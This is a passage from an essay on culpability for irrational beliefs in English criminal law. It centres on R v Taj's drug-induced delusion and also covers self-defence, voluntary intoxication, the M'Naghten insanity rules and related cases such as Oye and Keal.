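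In 2024, Cusimano and other colleagues described a more precise version of the ordinary view. Their participants thought that people can use reasoning to reach a rational belief, but can't simply override that reasoning to adopt an irrational one. This is closer to Schmidt's position than to the idea that we choose our beliefs freely. It also fits Clifford's shipowner, who couldn't just decide that his ship was safe and had to find reasons first.

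## A drug-induced delusion in court: R v Taj

Like Clifford's shipowner, who silenced his doubts, Simon Taj seems to have caused his own false belief, in his case by drinking heavily and taking cocaine. He almost killed a stranger because of that belief, and English judges had to decide whether he could use it in his defence.

### An electrician by the Thames

The Court of Appeal's judgment in *Taj v The Crown* (2018), which lawyers know as R v Taj, describes the incident. At about two o'clock on Sunday 31 January 2016, Taj was driving a rented van beside the Thames in London when he came across a smoking, broken-down car and its driver, an electrician named Mohammed Awain. Taj stopped to help but soon grew suspicious. He asked to see Awain's driving licence, walked out of earshot and rang 999 to report a possible bomb. Then he asked to look inside the car. He was wearing a high-visibility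 jacket, so Awain took him for a security officer and opened the boot, which contained wires and electrical equipment.

Police officers inspected the scene and quickly concluded that Awain was not a terrorist. While they were there, an attempt to jump-start the car produced sparks and enough smoke to block the road. Taj ran towards Lambeth Bridge and, by his own account, tried to keep other people away. The police left and Taj drove off too, but he couldn't stop thinking about the bomb. At about 2.46 he came back with a tyre lever. Awain was on the phone, and Taj thought he was asking how to detonate it. Taj hit him around the head several times, while Awain tried to protect himself by pushing his head into a bicycle stand. When an officer tried to restrain Taj, he asked her, "why are you arresting me he's the terrorist".

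At the trial, psychiatrists for both sides agreed that drugs, or drugs and alcohol, had made Taj psychotic. He had drunk heavily from Friday into the early hours of Saturday, and had another four pints on Saturday night. He had also used cocaine in the weeks before. But nobody took a blood sample, and there was no evidence that he had any drink or drugs in his system during the attack. The prosecution accepted that he really believed Awain was a terrorist. Taj admitted he had known by 21 that alcohol and cocaine could make him paranoid.

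The judge ruled that Taj could not rely on self-defence, which left the jury to decide what he had intended. They convicted him unanimously of attempted murder. The judge imposed an extended sentence of 19 years, with 14 in custody and five on licence. The Court of Appeal dismissed his appeal in July 2018.

Taj had a little evidence for his suspicion at first, but after the police arrived he had an excellent reason to drop it. On the evidence account, his belief was plainly irrational by the time he picked up the tyre lever. But that didn't settle the legal question, because English law allows self-defence based on an irrational belief.

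### When a mistake is a defence

In a case from the 1980s, Gladstone Williams thought he saw a man attacking a youth, and hit the man. The youth had just committed a robbery, and the man was trying to stop him from escaping. The trial judge told the jury that Williams's mistake had to be reasonable. The Court of Appeal held that it only had to be genuine.

Parliament put this rule into section 76 of the Criminal Justice and Immigration Act 2008. Self-defence, which includes the defence of others, requires that the defendant genuinely believed force was necessary and that the force was reasonable in the circumstances as he believed them to be. Force that was disproportionate in those circumstances can't be reasonable. Whether the belief was reasonable matters only as evidence of whether he genuinely held it.

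This is close to Parfit's way of judging acts, since the jury has to ask what would have been reasonable if the defendant's beliefs had been true. But under subsection (5), a defendant can't rely on "any mistaken belief attributable to intoxication that was voluntarily induced".

### Attributable to intoxication

Since nobody could show that Taj was intoxicated on the Sunday afternoon, the appeal depended largely on the meaning of "attributable". His lawyers argued that the exception applies only while drink or drugs are active in the body. They relied on a 2013 decision about a man named Harris, who became psychotic after he stopped a bout of heavy drinking. He heard voices and set fire to his own house, endangering the neighbours. The Court of Appeal quashed his conviction, holding that the rules on drunkenness didn't apply to someone who was ill rather than drunk. Lord Justice Hughes warned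 that a great many mental illnesses originate in something the patient did wrong.

The prosecution relied on DPP v Majewski, a House of Lords decision from the 1970s. Majewski had assaulted several people, including police officers, and said that drink and drugs had left him unaware of what he was doing. The law lords held that this was no defence to assault, because getting into such a state is itself reckless. In Taj's case, the Court of Appeal saw no reason why the rule should stop applying once the drink or drugs had left the body. It also cited an early statement of the idea of culpable ignorance, from a 1551 case in which the judges recalled Aristotle's view that a drunken killer deserves double punishment, since he "is the Cause of his own Ignorance".

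The court therefore held that the exception covers a mistake that follows "immediately and proximately" from earlier drinking or drug-taking, but not long-term mental illness that years of drinking or drug use may have brought on. This is a sensible reading of "attributable", since a hangover is attributable to intoxication even though the sufferer may be sober. It is harder to say how anyone is supposed to tell a short psychosis triggered by drink from the first episode of a lasting illness.

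In *Defending the delusional, the irrational, and the dangerous*, Child, Crombag and Sullivan (2020), two lawyers and a neuroscientist, object mainly that the court had far too much faith in medical science. Delusions can come from intoxication, withdrawal, damage caused by long-term drinking, or an unrelated illness, and doctors often can't tell which. In a companion article, *Drunk, dangerous and delusional*, Crombag, Child and Sullivan (2020) cite a three-year follow-up of 535 people initially diagnosed with cannabis-induced psychosis. Doctors later diagnosed 44.5 per cent of them with a disorder related to schizophrenia. In a Finnish study, 46 per cent of patients with cannabis-induced psychosis were later diagnosed with schizophrenia, compared with only 5 per cent of those with alcohol-induced psychosis.

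These figures show that a first diagnosis is an unreliable basis for a long prison sentence. The drug may still have played a part in the first episode, since cannabis can cause a psychotic episode in someone who is also prone to schizophrenia.

Taj became manic in prison, and his psychiatrist, Dr Reid, changed his diagnosis to bipolar disorder. Reid now thought it "certainly very possible" that Taj had been experiencing symptoms of mental illness on the day of the attack, independently of drink or drugs. The Court of Appeal replied that the possibility of another cause had no bearing on whether drink and drugs were the actual cause, as Taj had agreed they were. Child and colleagues find this wholly unconvincing, and they seem right. The prosecution must prove its case beyond reasonable doubt, and a real possibility that illness caused the delusion is a reason for doubt. Taj's agreement is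 weak evidence, since he gave it before he knew he might have bipolar disorder.

They also complain that the rule applies whether or not the defendant had any warning. Taj had plenty, but a student who becomes psychotic the morning after trying cocaine for the first time would also lose the defence. No similar rule applies to a patient who carelessly stops taking antipsychotic medication and then attacks somebody, though that patient may have had more warning than the student.

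### Three men with a tyre lever

Suppose three men each mistakenly become certain that a motorist is about to set off a bomb, and each hits the motorist with a tyre lever to stop him. A hoaxer has fooled the first man with a realistic fake. The second has schizophrenia. The third is psychotic after a weekend of drinking and taking cocaine. English law treats the three men very differently.

| | Victim of a hoax | Man with schizophrenia | Man psychotic after drinking and cocaine |
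| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Main defence | Self-defence | Insanity | None, if the court follows Taj |
| Burden of proof | The prosecution must disprove self-defence beyond reasonable doubt | He must show that he was probably insane | The prosecution must prove that he intended serious harm or death |
| Likely result | Acquittal | Not guilty by reason of insanity, if he meets the legal test | Conviction |

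The insanity verdict is a special kind of acquittal, after which the court can send the person to hospital, order supervision in the community, or discharge them.

### The M'Naghten rules

The test of insanity dates from 1843. That January, Daniel M'Naghten shot Edward Drummond, private secretary to the prime minister, Robert Peel, apparently mistaking him for Peel. The jury found M'Naghten not guilty on the ground of insanity. After debating the verdict, the House of Lords put five questions about insanity to the judges, whose answers appear in *M'Naghten's Case*.

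The judges said that juries should presume everyone to be sane. To establish insanity, a defendant must prove that a disease of the mind gave him such a "defect of reason" that he didn't know the nature and quality of his act, or didn't know that it was wrong. The traditional example of not knowing the nature and quality of an act is a man who cuts someone's throat believing that he is slicing a loaf of bread.

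Another answer concerned people with a "partial delusion" who are not insane in other ways. The judges said such a person should be treated as if the facts he imagines were real. If he kills a man who he wrongly believes is trying to kill him, he is exempt from punishment. But he is liable to punishment if he kills a man in revenge, wrongly believing that the man has ruined his reputation and fortune, because nobody may kill for that reason even if the injury is real.

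This treats the deluded person much as Locke treated the man who thinks he is a king. One belief is mad, and the law holds him to ordinary standards for whatever he does about it. That is fair if the illness has not affected the rest of his mind. But if the same illness that convinced the second man of his ruin also made killing seem the only possible response, it would be rather arbitrary to punish him and spare the man who thought he was fighting for his life. One of the judges, Mr Justice Maule, had reasonably objected to answering such general questions without a particular case or any argument from counsel. M'Naghten himself thought the Tories were persecuting him, and it isn't clear that he would have been excused under the other judges' test.

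In *R v Keal* (2022), Jonathan Keal tried to extend the rule about imagined facts. He had attacked his father, mother and grandmother during a psychosis, while apologizing and shouting that it wasn't him but the devil. His lawyers argued that if the court treated his delusion as real, the attacks were the devil's acts and not his. The Court of Appeal replied that he still had to show he didn't know he was doing wrong, and that believing he had no choice was not enough. It added that a defendant must have been unaware both that the act was illegal and that ordinary people would consider it wrong.

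Keal's apologies suggested that he knew he was doing wrong. The man with schizophrenia in the bomb example doesn't, because he thinks he is saving lives and expects the police to be grateful. Child and colleagues argue that Taj should have had an insanity verdict for much the same reason, and his surprise at his arrest supports them. They also think it misleading to say that he understood the nature of his act just because he knew he was hitting a person, since he thought he was stopping a bomber. However, both sides at his trial agreed that he was not legally insane. Even after diagnosing bipolar disorder, Reid didn't support an insanity defence, because he was no longer convinced that a clear delusion about a bomb had motivated the attack.

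### Can an insane person claim self-defence?

A deluded defendant may prefer to claim self-defence, because it leads to an ordinary acquittal and the prosecution has to disprove it. Seun Oye tried this in *SO v The Crown* (2013), a Court of Appeal case that lawyers call R v Oye. He had hidden above the ceiling of a coffee shop's staff room and thrown crockery at police officers, whom he took for agents of evil spirits. At the police station the next day, he saw the officers' faces as demonic and attacked them, breaking one woman's jaw.

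The prosecution accepted that Oye genuinely believed he was in danger. His lawyer argued that the jury therefore had to decide whether his force would have been reasonable against evil spirits, rather than against police officers. The Court of Appeal disagreed, saying that the second part of self-defence includes an objective standard and that it makes little sense "to talk of the reasonable lunatic". The judges also worried that a defendant's chances of acquittal would otherwise increase with the severity of his delusions, and that he would go free without treatment or supervision. They replaced Oye's convictions with verdicts of not guilty by reason of insanity. Since he had recovered by then, they gave him an absolute discharge.

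Less than two weeks later, the court took the same position in *Press and Another v Regina*. It held that a jury judging whether force was reasonable should disregard a belief that the force was needed if that belief came from an insane delusion about the threat.

The worry about public safety is real. Suppose the evidence leaves a 70 per cent chance that drink caused a man's psychosis and a 30 per cent chance that illness did. The prosecution can't prove beyond reasonable doubt that drink was the cause, and the man can't show that he was probably insane. If the jury has to judge his use of force as if his delusion were true, he may go free without treatment.

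But the rule is hard to defend as an interpretation of section 76. Parliament told juries to judge force by the circumstances as the defendant believed them to be, and made an exception for voluntary intoxication but not for insanity. Child and colleagues point out that letting a deluded man rely on his belief that force was necessary is useless if the jury must then ignore that belief when deciding how much force was reasonable. Under the rule, a sane man can rely on a wildly unreasonable mistake, but someone whose illness has made him incapable of being reasonable can't. This did Oye little harm because he could have an insanity verdict instead, but Taj didn't get one.

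The Court of Appeal gave the Oye rule as a second reason for dismissing Taj's appeal. It said that even if drink had not caused his belief, no jury could have found the force he used reasonable. It noted that Awain was unarmed, that the police had cleared him, and that he had tried to get away. The first two points are about the real Awain, not the bomber Taj thought he was fighting. The third matters even on Taj's own account, since he admitted that he may have gone on hitting Awain over the head when Awain was on the ground. A jury might have thought this excessive even against a terrorist, but it never had the chance to consider the question.

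Psychiatric evidence can still help a defendant in less extreme cases. According to *Self-Defence and the Reliability of Expert Evidence*, a later ruling held that post-traumatic stress disorder may be relevant to what threat a person believed he faced and how much force he thought he needed. The jury can consider his belief about the force needed when deciding whether the force he used was reasonable, but that belief isn't decisive.

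### Irrationality, fault and danger

Subsection (5) applies only to voluntary intoxication, so it isn't a legal version of the source account, even though it singles out beliefs by their cause. If someone had secretly put the drugs in Taj's drink, the same chemicals could have produced the same delusion, and the exception wouldn't have applied. The exception doesn't depend on how irrational the belief was either, since a sober person can rely on a very silly belief in self-defence. (The law on rape is stricter, and requires a belief in consent to be reasonable.) The exception exists because people are at fault for choosing to get drunk, and their blame for acting on the belief comes from that choice.

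Taj's earlier fault only roughly matches the crime he was convicted of, though. The judge told him that he had created a "ticking time bomb" by taking substances that he knew could make him dangerous, and refused to shorten his sentence because of his psychosis. That is a fair description of the earlier fault, but the Court of Appeal accepted that Taj may not have foreseen attacking an innocent person with murderous intent. He did wrong on Friday and Saturday by taking a risk, but he was convicted of attempted murder. A drunk driver who kills a pedestrian commits a serious crime, but it isn't murder. The jury did find that Taj intended to kill, but he believed the man was about to blow people up, which makes him less wicked than most people who attempt murder.

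In 1975 a government committee under Lord Butler proposed a separate offence of dangerous intoxication for people who do harm in such a state. Such an offence would more closely match what Taj was to blame for.

The rule in Oye's case applies regardless of fault, even to people who are in no way responsible for their illness, and the judges defended it mainly by pointing to the danger such people may pose. The comparison with Taj is uncomfortable because Oye had been smoking more cannabis in the two weeks before his arrest, and a psychiatrist thought that this had precipitated his psychosis. The prosecution had planned to argue that he was therefore responsible for his delusions, but it dropped the argument when the psychiatrists agreed that he had acted because of psychosis and not intoxication. Taj injured his victim far more badly and had clearer warnings from his past, but the difference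 between Oye's absolute discharge and Taj's 19-year sentence still depended a good deal on how the experts described the cause.

### Are deluded people responsible?

Some legal systems have treated psychosis as enough to remove responsibility. When Anders Breivik murdered 77 people in 2011, Norwegian law exempted anyone who was psychotic at the time of a crime, whether or not the psychosis explained the crime. One pair of psychiatrists concluded that Breivik was psychotic, partly because he thought he had the right to decide who should live and die. A second pair thought he was an extremist with a personality disorder. The court found him sane and convicted him.

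The philosophers Lisa Bortolotti and Matteo Mameli and the psychiatrist Matthew Broome discussed Anders Breivik's case in 2014. They argued that delusions are neither necessary nor sufficient for criminal insanity, and that a diagnosis doesn't settle the question either. This seems right. A man who thinks his neighbours are robots may still know that he shouldn't steal a bicycle. If Breivik's delusion was only partial, the M'Naghten judges would have held him responsible, because even if he had really belonged to an order of knights defending Europe, as he claimed, that would not have entitled him to shoot teenagers at a summer camp.

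Whether people are to blame for having delusions is a separate question. In *Are Delusions Bad for You?*, Bortolotti summarizes an argument she made with the philosopher Kengo Miyazono that they generally aren't. One reason is that biases, impaired reasoning and strong motives make it very hard for them to believe anything else. Another is that a delusion can do some good. A person who feels that everything around them has become strange and significant may be too anxious to concentrate, and a delusion can end this by explaining the feeling. Bortolotti and Miyazono call a delusion epistemically innocent if it prevents serious harm to the person's ability to learn and think and no better belief is available.

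The first reason is better than the second when someone else gets hurt, because even if believing in a bomb had helped Taj to concentrate, that would be little comfort to Awain. But the first reason needs care, because a bias can make the truth harder to believe without making it impossible. Keal's father briefly got through to him by shouting at him to stop, and one of the psychiatrists called Keal's delusion "budgeable".

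People sometimes also help sustain a delusion by avoiding evidence against it, much as self-deceivers do. The belief then partly reflects what they want, but illness may still excuse them. Taj didn't avoid the evidence, since he called the police himself and they examined the car in front of him. If he couldn't take in what they had found, it is hard to blame him for what he believed that afternoon. But Bortolotti and Miyazono's argument concerns the moment when a person adopts the delusion, so he could still be blamed for the drinking and the cocaine.

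### Proposals for reform

Child and colleagues want courts to apply the intoxication rules only to people with drugs active in their bodies, to widen the insanity defence, and to let other mentally disordered defendants rely on what they believed unless they were at fault for believing it. Under the first two proposals, Taj would probably have gone to hospital instead of prison. That would be appropriate if he has bipolar disorder. It is less satisfying when a defendant knows that cocaine makes him attack people and takes it anyway, because he would get the same verdict as a person with schizophrenia who has done nothing wrong.

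Judges have been reluctant to change the insanity rules, and in Keal's case the Court of Appeal said that such changes were for Parliament. The Law Commission, which advises the government on reforming the law of England and Wales, published a discussion paper on insanity in 2013 but then put the project aside. It is now reviewing the law of homicide, and its *Homicide law* (2025) lists self-defence among the subjects under review. According to its *Law of homicide* (2026), the Commission expects to consult on defences in the summer of 2027 and publish its final report in 2028. But the review covers only homicide, and Awain survived, so a case like Taj's may fall outside it.
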